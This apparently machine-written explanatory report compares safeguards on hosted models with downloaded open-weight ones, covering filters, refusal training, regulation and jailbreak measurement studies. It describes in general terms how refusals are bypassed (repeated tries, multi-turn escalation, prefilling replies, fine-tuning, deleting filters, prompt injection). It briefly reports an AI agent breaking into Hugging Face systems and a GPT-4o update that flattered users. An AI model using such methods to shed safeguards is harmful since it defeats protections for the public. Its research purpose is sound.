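# Missing input and output controls on open-weight language models

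## Which safeguards a hosted model has and a downloaded model lacks

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever has them can run and change it. People can use a hosted model only through a provider's service, so the provider can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use and change it. ChatGPT and Claude run on hosted models, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight.

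Providers of hosted models usually run separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns. A download either lacks these programs or includes them as extras that the person running the model can leave out. The download does include the cautious behavior trained into the weights, but a determined user can often remove that too.

### From weights to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the weights yield a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software picks one of them, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end. If x is the text at the start and the reply consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of that reply is

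P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where every factor comes from the same weights. No step in this loop checks the finished reply. Because of the randomness, the same request can also get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

In the starting text x, the user's question usually comes after standing instructions from the deployer, the person or organisation that runs a model and offers it to users. These instructions, called the system prompt, might tell the assistant to discuss only a bank's own products. A fixed format called a chat template marks which text comes from the deployer, the user, a tool or the model. Training teaches the model to treat the marked parts differently, but the markers are tokens like any others, and someone who runs the model privately can write all of them.

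Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the weights so that the opening words of a refusal become very likely after such a request, but no separate rule enforces the refusal. Because the change is in the weights, copying the weights copies it too.

### Open-weight and open-source

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of the strongest downloadable models are not open-source, though people often call them that, because their releases leave out the training data and the training software. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, produced the framework together.

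In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (G7, 2026) proposed four labels. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the weights, the training code, the code needed to run the model, and all the training data. "Open Source AI" allows training data to be left out where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights AI" includes the weights and the code needed to run the model, under a licence without restrictions. "Weights Available AI" includes the same material under a licence with restrictions, such as limits on commercial use. The choice of label makes little difference to the missing controls, because the weights are public in all four cases and a licence that forbids a use provides no way to detect it.

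The G7 glossary also distinguishes an AI model, the component that produces results, from the AI system around it. Input and output checks are part of the system, so a developer can publish a complete, working model without them.

### Two requests through a hosted service

Suppose two people send requests to a hosted model. One asks for a program that would break into a company's payroll server. The other, who looks after a hospital's network, pastes in unfamiliar code found on one of its machines and asks what it does.

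The provider of a hosted model can adjust its safeguards based on what it knows about an account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts the company has assessed as higher risk. Security specialists can verify their identity and apply for wider access.

The next safeguard is the input filter, a separate program that checks a request before the model sees it. It may be a guard model, a language model trained to classify requests or replies as allowed or not. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Fable models and on the files, search results and stored memories that the models read, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Both of our requests concern attack code, so both may set off the filter. In Anthropic's apps a blocked cybersecurity request normally goes to a less capable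 model instead.

If a request gets through, the model itself may refuse it. OpenAI tested this with the surrounding safeguards off, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity prompts designed to get past refusal training, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The model would most likely refuse a direct request for a program to break into a computer system.

An output filter checks any reply the model produces before the user sees it. OpenAI's monitor has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, then a slower model determines which threat category, if any, a reply falls into and blocks the high-risk ones. In some higher-risk uses, additional classifiers track the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each token. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the reply pauses while another check runs.

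The provider also monitors accounts over time. At OpenAI, accounts that reach a risk threshold can go to a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, and the company can suspend or ban them. This monitoring matters when someone splits a break-in into innocent-looking requests made on different days, since each request might pass the filters alone.

Finally, developers of closed models can update filters, revoke access or shut a model down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

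A hosted model's safeguards can hinder legitimate users. Anthropic tells users of the Fable models to expect frequent switching on cybersecurity work, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company's extra checks can slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive ones.

### The same requests on a private computer

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves, a program wraps their request in the chat template, runs the model on it, and displays the reply. Nobody checks an account or scans the request, no second program holds back the reply, and the only log is one the user chooses to keep.

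Someone using a downloaded model to attack a payroll server faces only one safeguard, refusal training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model. Refusal training does not require that control, but someone with the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests of hacking skill, a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

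The administrator gets an answer, and the hospital's data stays in the building. Something similar happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public site for sharing models. An autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its infrastructure, and its staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), those models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own copy of GLM-5.2. Hugging Face later advised keeping the safeguards on hosted systems and having a vetted private model ready for work that they reject. One incident cannot show how often defenders run into this problem, but it does show that the lack of a filter can help some people who are doing nothing wrong.

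The other major safeguard a downloaded model lacks is later repair by its developer. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it reaches users only if the people running the old one switch. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o reversal with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month that the company cannot reliably recall.

| Control | Where it sits | Who operates it | Travels with the weights? | Can the holder disable it? |
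|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Provider's access system | Provider | No | Nothing to disable |
| System prompt | Text in front of the conversation | Provider or deployer | No | Yes, by rewriting or deleting it |
| Input filter | Separate program before the model | Provider, or a deployer who adds one | No, though a developer may publish one alongside | Yes |
| Refusal training | Weights | Developer, before release | Yes | Often, by changing the weights |
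| Removal of dangerous material from the training data | Weights, as missing knowledge | Developer, before training | Yes | There is no switch, but the holder can supply the material again |
| Output filter | Separate program after the model | Provider, or a deployer who adds one | No, though a developer may publish one alongside | Yes |
| Labels marking text or images as AI-made | Usually the provider's software | Provider | Mostly no | Yes |
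| Usage logs, suspensions and bans | Provider's servers | Provider | No | Nothing to disable |
| Later fixes and withdrawal | Provider's servers | Provider | No | Yes, by keeping the old copy |

Only two rows of the table have a "yes" in the fourth column, and both describe work that the developer has to finish before release. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after the weights are released. That is slightly too strong even by their own account, because they also rank filtering the training data among the most durable defences.

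### Three people with different aims

A small company that downloads an open-weight model to answer customers' questions may want safeguards but have added none, perhaps because nobody told it that the model came without them. The company can fix this because it controls the server. It can require accounts, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and keep logs, which would restore much of the protection a hosted model has.

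An outsider who wants to misuse the company's assistant can only supply text and cannot change the weights or settings. One method is a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its refusal training should prevent. Another is prompt injection, where the outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Researchers call this agent hijacking when the model can act by sending messages or running programs. The outsider cannot turn off any filter that the company has added, though the filter may miss some attacks.

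The same filter does not stop someone who has the weights and wants the safeguards gone. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" for such a person to disable. That person can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can weaken its refusals. This is one form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that weakens its safeguards. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much tampering it withstands before it fails.

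Tampering can happen by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training, so the small company could weaken its own assistant by training it on product information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to tamper deliberately. This only partly reduces the risk, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

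### Attack success rate and its limits

Researchers usually report how well these safeguards hold as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a grader judges to have worked:

attack success rate = attempts that the grader counts as successes ÷ all attempts

The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a rate of 30% in one paper often can't be validly compared with a rate of 60% in another.

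The test prompts differ. In one widely used set, Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity and found that one clearly broke the policy it was meant to break, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers such prompts gets a bad score for ordinary helpfulness. Prompts can also favour one model over another. OpenAI made its fixed jailbreak test with attacker programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and on the high-risk biology prompts GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% while Astra refused 97.3%. Some of that gap is real improvement, but some comes from choosing prompts that were likely to beat the older models. OpenAI warns against reading the low figures as typical of normal use.

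The number of tries matters as much. If a single try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1% and 392 tries, that chance is 98%. One published study allowed its own attack that many replies per prompt and a rival attack only one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%.

Then there is the grader's own error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected rate is

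TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from the same paper, the true attack success rate is 50% for each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured success rates can still be 46% for one system and 60% for the other if the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight graders on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under one attack, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. One grader rated the newer model as more than twice as vulnerable as the older one, largely because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs as successful attacks, while another rated the older model as more vulnerable. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point,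 not ground truth, but the spread among the graders does not depend on them.

The rates are still useful for comparisons. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared two graders across 79 models and found that they gave different rates but ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. Very large gaps also remain when the grader changes. All eight graders used by Wan and colleagues scored an attack that altered the model's internals at least 58 percentage points higher than one that worked through the prompt.

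## Why developers release models without these controls

Filters are usually missing from a download because the weights cannot run them and the developer expects the deployer to add them. Developers defend this by pointing out that different deployers need different rules. Cost and competition are also reasons, and the main laws on AI models do not require a developer to publish a filter with its weights.

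### A filter needs its own software

A model's weights need a separate program to run them, and that program often comes from someone other than the model's developer. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on personal computers. One version works with llama.cpp, a free program that a separate project maintains. Meta cannot make llama.cpp check requests, and even if the program included a check, users could delete it from their own copies.

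For this reason, Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their research agenda for open-weight models, though they think releasing filters alongside the weights can be very valuable.

The fact that filters are easy to remove does not explain why an honest company has to find its own. Developers already publish optional extras. Meta's documentation page for one model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists a smaller model called a drafter, which proposes several tokens at a time so that the main model can work faster. Meta could publish a guard model in the same way, but it released only the weights in full and compressed form, the drafter and a component that processes images. The page also has instructions for about ten programs that can run the model, and none of them adds a filter.

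According to *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, Meta's documentation for one of the Llama 4 models it released in 2025, all of the company's demonstration programs included filters by default. A developer who started from one of these programs would have had filters unless they removed them.

### Who pays for the filter

A filter needs memory. The smaller compressed version of Muse Glimmer takes up about 17 GB for text alone, or about 20 GB with image input and the drafter, and Meta designed it for graphics cards with 24 GB. In the same month the French developer Mistral AI published a guard model called Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters. If each parameter takes two bytes, a common format, the guard model's weights need

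3 billion × 2 bytes = 6 GB

The guard model's 6 GB won't fit on the card alongside the full Muse Glimmer setup, and it barely fits alongside the text-only one. A home user would have to compress the guard model, give up a feature or buy a card with more memory. A company with its own servers can easily spare 6 GB.

Filters also add delay. An input filter normally has to finish before the model starts. An output filter that checks whole replies has to wait for the last token, so the user cannot read the answer as the model writes it. Shieldstral outputs its classification as a single token, which keeps its own computation short but does not remove that wait. A deployer can check the reply in pieces instead, but the filter then has to classify unfinished text.

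Adding these controls also takes engineering work. Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 AI experts in November 2024 to discuss safety and openness. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), report that safety tools often duplicate each other and fail to work together, which makes them slower and more expensive to deploy. This mostly affects people building on open models, since most hosted models come with some filtering built in.

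Deployers bear nearly all of these costs, which could easily lead a small company to run a model without a filter but give a developer little reason not to publish one. The developer's own cost is training the guard model, which several large developers have done. Casper and colleagues list Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, Granite Guardian from IBM and NemoGuard from NVIDIA, and Meta has the Llama Guard series.

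### Different deployers need different rules

Developers have a good argument against building one fixed policy into a general-purpose model. Mistral AI points out in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) that the same content can be acceptable in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform, and concludes that no single set of harm categories is correct. For example, a filter that suits a children's homework assistant would have blocked the hospital administrator's request for help with unfamiliar attack code.

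Meta's *Llama Protections* similarly recommends checking everything that goes into and comes out of a model against the deployer's own content guidelines, and warns that no single guardrail prevents all risks. François and colleagues describe a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model.

Shieldstral is Mistral's attempt to build a filter around this idea. Most guard models are trained on a fixed list of harm categories, so a deployer with different rules has to retrain them. With Shieldstral, the deployer writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence against a protected group. The model returns a score between zero and one, and the deployer sets the score at which the system blocks the text.

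A developer can ship a filter with default settings that the deployer is free to change, which answers the objection to a fixed policy and weakens the case for shipping no filter. Mistral already offers adjustable filters on its hosted service. According to Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a customer can set a separate threshold for each category of harm or turn a category off. Some rules also vary little between products. Hardly any legitimate deployer wants a model to produce sexual material involving children, and François and colleagues note that existing law on such material can require controls on a system's inputs and outputs.

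### What developers say about responsibility

In its 2024 documentation for Mistral Large 2, Mistral AI states that the model "does not have any moderation mechanisms" and that the company looks forward to working with the community on guardrails for settings that need moderated output. Under the licence, users are solely responsible for the outputs they generate and must cover Mistral against claims arising from their use of the model.

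Although the model came without a moderation system, it had some resistance of its own to hostile prompts. Researchers at the network equipment company Cisco later tested it with 1,024 such prompts, each sent as a single message, and about 22% succeeded (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*).

A few months after releasing Mistral Large 2, Mistral AI began offering developers the moderation service it used in its own chat assistant, Le Chat. *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) calls system-level guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments". Mistral evidently thought filters were worth having, but people who downloaded the weights had to arrange their own.

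Meta describes a similar division of labour in the Llama 4 documentation. It trains the model to meet a standard set of safety goals, and developers are then "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Meta also says that large language models are not designed to be deployed in isolation and that developers should use additional guardrails, including those it publishes.

The advice had changed little by August 2026. Meta strongly recommends deploying Muse Glimmer as part of a larger system with additional guardrails, and tells developers to do their own safety testing. It also suggests having a person confirm any action the model cannot undo. If people under 18 may use the product, the deployer is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to them.

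NVIDIA also has a page for Muse Glimmer, where it tells deployers to add appropriate guardrails and states that "Users are responsible for model inputs and outputs." This can work when a company with a legal department puts the model into a product. But someone who downloads the model to use at home is both the deployer and the user, so nobody else is left to add the safeguards.

For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Llama 4 together with Llama Guard 3, which filtered the prompts and the replies. It describes the same kind of test for Muse Glimmer, but does not name the filters it used. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer without filters is therefore running a different system from the one in those tests, and may see more harmful replies than Meta did.

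François and colleagues observe that where regulation is absent or still changing, companies often add safeguards to protect their reputations. A bank has a strong incentive to do this, but an anonymous website has almost none.

### What competition rewards

Developers mostly advertise what their models can do. Meta released a much larger model in October 2026 under the headline *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The marketing also appeals to national rivalry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay alongside Muse Glimmer and criticised American "restrictions" that he said benefit "foreign labs".

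The documentation for Muse Glimmer has a similar emphasis. Its main table compares the model with two rivals on 24 benchmarks, two of which measure safety. To Meta's credit, it published both safety results even though Google's Gemma 4 did better on each.

Competition is a fairly weak explanation for missing filters, because capability benchmarks normally measure the model by itself. Publishing an optional filter with the weights would not lower the score. Competition matters more for refusal training, which changes the weights and can make a model refuse harmless requests, so that it looks worse to customers. Meta writes that it put great emphasis on reducing Llama 4's refusals of harmless prompts. That work helps legitimate users and is not evidence of neglect, but it does show that customers notice needless refusals sooner than failures to refuse harmful requests.

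Chang and colleagues link a laboratory's priorities to how well its models resist attack. They infer that developers such as Meta and Mistral put capability first and leave defences to the deployer, while Google and OpenAI are more cautious. In their tests of eight models, attacks over long conversations succeeded least often against Google's Gemma 3 and most often against Mistral Large 2.

The comparison is too uneven to prove the point. The Gemma model had 1 billion parameters and Mistral Large 2 had 123 billion, so size could account for part of the difference. Gemma also failed on about 15% of single-message attacks, slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen3, which the researchers place in the capability-first group. Meta's and Mistral's written statements are better evidence than the attack results of how those companies divide the work.

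Private companies also currently have limited incentives to research safeguards that would last after release, according to Casper and colleagues. Any technical safeguard can withstand only a limited amount of tampering, which makes the work a risky investment for researchers too.

### What developers document

Casper and colleagues also examined what developers report about safeguards that could survive release. They identified the ten organisations with the most all-time downloads on Hugging Face, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a general-purpose language model that year. Neither Meta nor Mistral is among the ten. They then read the technical report or documentation for each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model.

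Six of the ten developers mention choosing or filtering training data for safety:

| Model | Developer | Space given to safety-related data selection |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences |
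| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention |
| LLaDA 8B | GSAI-ML | No mention |

Even the six are less reassuring than they look, because some of the longer descriptions concern safety examples added late in training, when the model may already have learned the dangerous material. Filtering that material out of the data at the start is the approach that might make a model harder to tamper with.

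None of the ten developers mentions training meant to make the safeguards resist tampering. Only OpenAI, in a separate paper on gpt-oss, reports testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harmful purposes. No developer describes a staged release for safety reasons or a method for tracing copies and modified versions.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. The missing techniques may not be widely used, developers may use them without writing about them, or the techniques may not yet work well enough. The survey also measures how much developers wrote, so a longer section gets a higher category whether or not the method works. The survey leaves out companion guard models.

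Chang and colleagues at Cisco read several of the same reports as Casper and colleagues but came to different conclusions. The Cisco researchers write that Alibaba did not acknowledge safety or security in its technical report, while Casper and colleagues found one to three sentences on safe data selection in the Qwen3 report. Chang and colleagues also say that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, but Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training from any of the three. The two groups probably counted different things, which is a good reason not to use either group's findings to rank developers.

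All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Meta's August 2026 documentation for Muse Glimmer describes training the model on examples of safe behaviour, rewarding it for following safety policies and teaching it to handle personal data carefully. It also reports tests of the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry. It does not mention tests of a tampered copy, although for its methods it refers readers to a separate safety report on the larger Muse Spark model.

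### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for developers who publish weights. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The duties also apply to developers outside Europe. De Gregorio (2025) explains in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the Act applies whenever someone makes a model available in the EU, for example by publishing it on Hugging Face.

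Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model as posing this risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

| Main duty under the AI Act | Ordinary model, not open-source | Ordinary open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open-source or not |
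|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

De Gregorio considers the term "free and open-source" too vague. If it required publishing the training data, most popular open-weight models would lose the exemption. If it meant only that the weights were public, capable and risky models might escape scrutiny. The Act's final wording settles much of the question about training data. Developers must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but not the training data itself. The licence must also let people access, use, change and share the model.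 Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence grants those permissions, but the research-only licence for Mistral Large 2 seems too restrictive to qualify.

The second worry remains because computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. De Gregorio points out that a fixed computing threshold can miss an efficient model with dangerous abilities and include an inefficient one without them.

A developer above the threshold must reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not require it to attach a filter. The Commission published the final version of the EU's voluntary code of practice in July 2025, and the code partly accounts for how little control a developer keeps after release. Signatories agree to use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. An optional filter on an open-weight model could hardly meet that standard alone.

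A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. De Gregorio objects that such broad duties favour closed models, because a developer that publishes weights cannot see or control what others do with them. In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to include a filter with released weights.

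China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and make them responsible for the content those services produce. They do not cover organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company may therefore have to control what its own chatbot produces while people abroad run the same weights without those controls.

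According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's chief executive said that the company's independent board would be able to approve safety criteria for model releases and review whether releases meet them. Meta also has an internal framework for its most advanced systems, which doesn't cover Muse Glimmer because that model is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway and rated its risks "moderate or lower". For cyberattacks and loss of control, it inferred that rating from the one it had given the stronger Muse Spark 1.0.

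## How well refusal training holds when nothing else checks the conversation

When a downloaded model runs without filters, only its refusal training can stop a harmful request. That training stops most hostile prompts sent as a single message, but far fewer attacks spread over several messages. It can fail almost completely when someone else writes the first words of the model's reply.

### A learned tendency, not a rule

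Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for declining such requests. The model usually extends what it learns to similar requests it has never seen, but nobody can look up exactly which requests it will refuse. A harmful request in an unusual style may resemble the ordinary requests in the training data more than the harmful ones, and the model may then answer it.

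A gradual conversation can cause the same mistake. Someone starts with harmless questions and moves towards a harmful goal in small steps, so no single message looks much like the requests the model learned to refuse. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined models' activations during such conversations. When a model received only the last message, its activations formed a separate group. When it also received the earlier messages, its activations could move towards those for harmless requests, even while it was writing a harmful answer. The researchers suggest that this may explain why the method works. They also found that a defence built around single prompts did not carry over to these conversations.

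Length alone does not seem to weaken refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals after one exchange with refusals in longer tasks, where the model uses software tools to work through a harmful job step by step. Across eight models, the two rates differed by about 6 percentage points on average. The longer tasks produced more refusals in four models and fewer in the other four. The prompts and tools also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The tests also did not include a determined attacker, who would rewrite each message in response to the model's last reply.

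### Cisco's tests of eight open-weight models

Cisco's November 2025 study tested models with both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapted to each reply. Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 single prompts from Cisco's private collection. For the conversations, they combined 96 harmful goals with five general strategies, such as escalating slowly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages and judged whether the attacker had reached the goal. The conversations averaged five to ten turns, where a turn is one message and its reply.

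| Model | Attack success rate, single prompts | Attack success rate, conversations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 times |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 times |
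| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 times |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 4.9 times |

Every model did worse in conversations than on single prompts, though the "2x to 10x" increase in failures that the researchers report is a slightly wider range than their own figures show. Single-prompt results predicted conversation results poorly. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b tied on single prompts, but Phi-4 failed far more often in conversations.

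Attack success depended more on the model than on the strategy. Across all five strategies, attacks succeeded 89% to 95% of the time against Mistral Large 2 and 20% to 33% of the time against Gemma. This suggests that the models with high success rates had a general weakness in conversation, and that fixing their response to one trick would not have helped much.

The rates do not measure how dangerous the replies were. Chang and colleagues counted a failure whenever a model produced harmful content, revealed its private system prompt, or otherwise got around its restrictions. Only 65 of the 1,024 single prompts concerned malicious code.

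The conversation test was also fairly small, with 499 reported conversations across all models. An even split would give each model about 62, far fewer than the 480 possible combinations of goal and strategy, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance. The gap between Gemma and Mistral Large 2 is too large to explain that way.

Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attacker and grader kept the method the same for every model. A more capable attacker would probably have found more weaknesses, and grading errors could have made the rates too high or too low. Cisco acknowledges in its disclaimer that the results may include false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the tests may give different figures.

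Cisco sells AI security products and ran these tests with one of them. According to the same disclaimer, one purpose of the findings is to show "the value of professional AI security solutions". That is a reason for caution, especially since outsiders cannot inspect the prompt collection. Cisco's single-prompt result for gpt-oss-20b, which implies a refusal rate of about 94%, does have some outside support. OpenAI measured refusal rates between 96.0% and 98.2% in its own jailbreak tests of the model.

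### What repeated tries add

A conversation gives an attacker more chances as well as more context. If an attack has a 13% chance of working on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

or about 75%. Five tries give about 50%. Cisco's conversations averaged five to ten turns, and their 64% average success rate falls between those two figures. The averages therefore cannot show whether conversation weakens refusals or simply gives the attacker more opportunities. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the same problem for research on such attacks in general, since a method's higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about what to try next, or just a larger number of attempts.

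Ten independent tries at Qwen3's single-prompt rate would succeed at least once about 74% of the time, yet conversations succeeded 86% of the time. For Gemma, the same calculation gives 81%, but the measured rate was 26%. Conversation therefore seems to have worked better against Qwen3 than repeated independent tries would, while Gemma's failures did not accumulate as they would over independent tries. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts.

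In practice, repeated tries are not independent, mainly because some requests are much more likely to get an answer than others. If a model always answered 13% of harmful requests and never answered the rest, the average success rate would be 13% whether each request was tried once or ten times.

Most cases lie somewhere between that extreme and full independence. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own chance of success and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between zero and one whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

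1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success and further tries help slowly. With α = 0.3 and β = 2, for example, the average chance on one try is again 13%, but an exact calculation for ten tries gives about 44%, well below 75%.

Experiments have found a similar slowdown. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), earlier jailbreak research found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, it would fall exponentially, which is much faster.

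On a private computer, nobody limits the number of attempts, and an attacker can also do better than independent tries by reading each refusal and changing the next message. Chang and colleagues did not measure this effect in their single-prompt test. They warn that resending the same prompt may succeed, and list tests with three or five repeats as future work.

### Cisco's 2026 tests of closed models

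Cisco's follow-up in May 2026 covered 15 closed models and did not retest the eight open-weight ones. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each model and made 6,986 attacks in conversations. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves.

Attack success rates in conversations ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, so a closed model's own refusals are not necessarily reliable. Five Claude models stayed between 11% and 16%, well below all eight open-weight models from the year before. This suggests that refusals can hold up much better in conversation than they did in most of the earlier group, but it does not measure the gap between open and closed models, because the two studies used different prompts and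 counted attacks differently.

The follow-up also shows that attacks do not always work better in conversations than in single prompts. The attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations, but the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in conversations fell from 88% to 43%. Someone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can often switch reasoning off, perhaps only to get faster answers.

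A firm first refusal may not protect the rest of a conversation either. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studies conversations in which users explain a harmless purpose after the model's first reply. Those that began with a hard refusal ended with about the same harmfulness scores as those that began more helpfully. The evidence is mixed, because safer first replies did predict safer conversations overall in a statistical model from the same paper.

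### Why the first few tokens matter

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced much of this fragility to what they call shallow safety alignment. They found that refusal training mainly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens and leaves those of later tokens nearly unchanged.

To measure it, they took 330 harmful requests and wrote a harmful answer to each with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose refusals no longer worked. They then moved through each answer one token at a time. At every position they compared the next-token probabilities of a model with refusal training and the same model before that training. The difference at position k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

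D(k) = Σᵥ p_tuned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log [p_tuned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ÷ p_untuned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

Here x is the request, y₁ to yₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the untuned model. Averaging D(k) over all answers that have a token at position k shows where in an answer the training had its effect.

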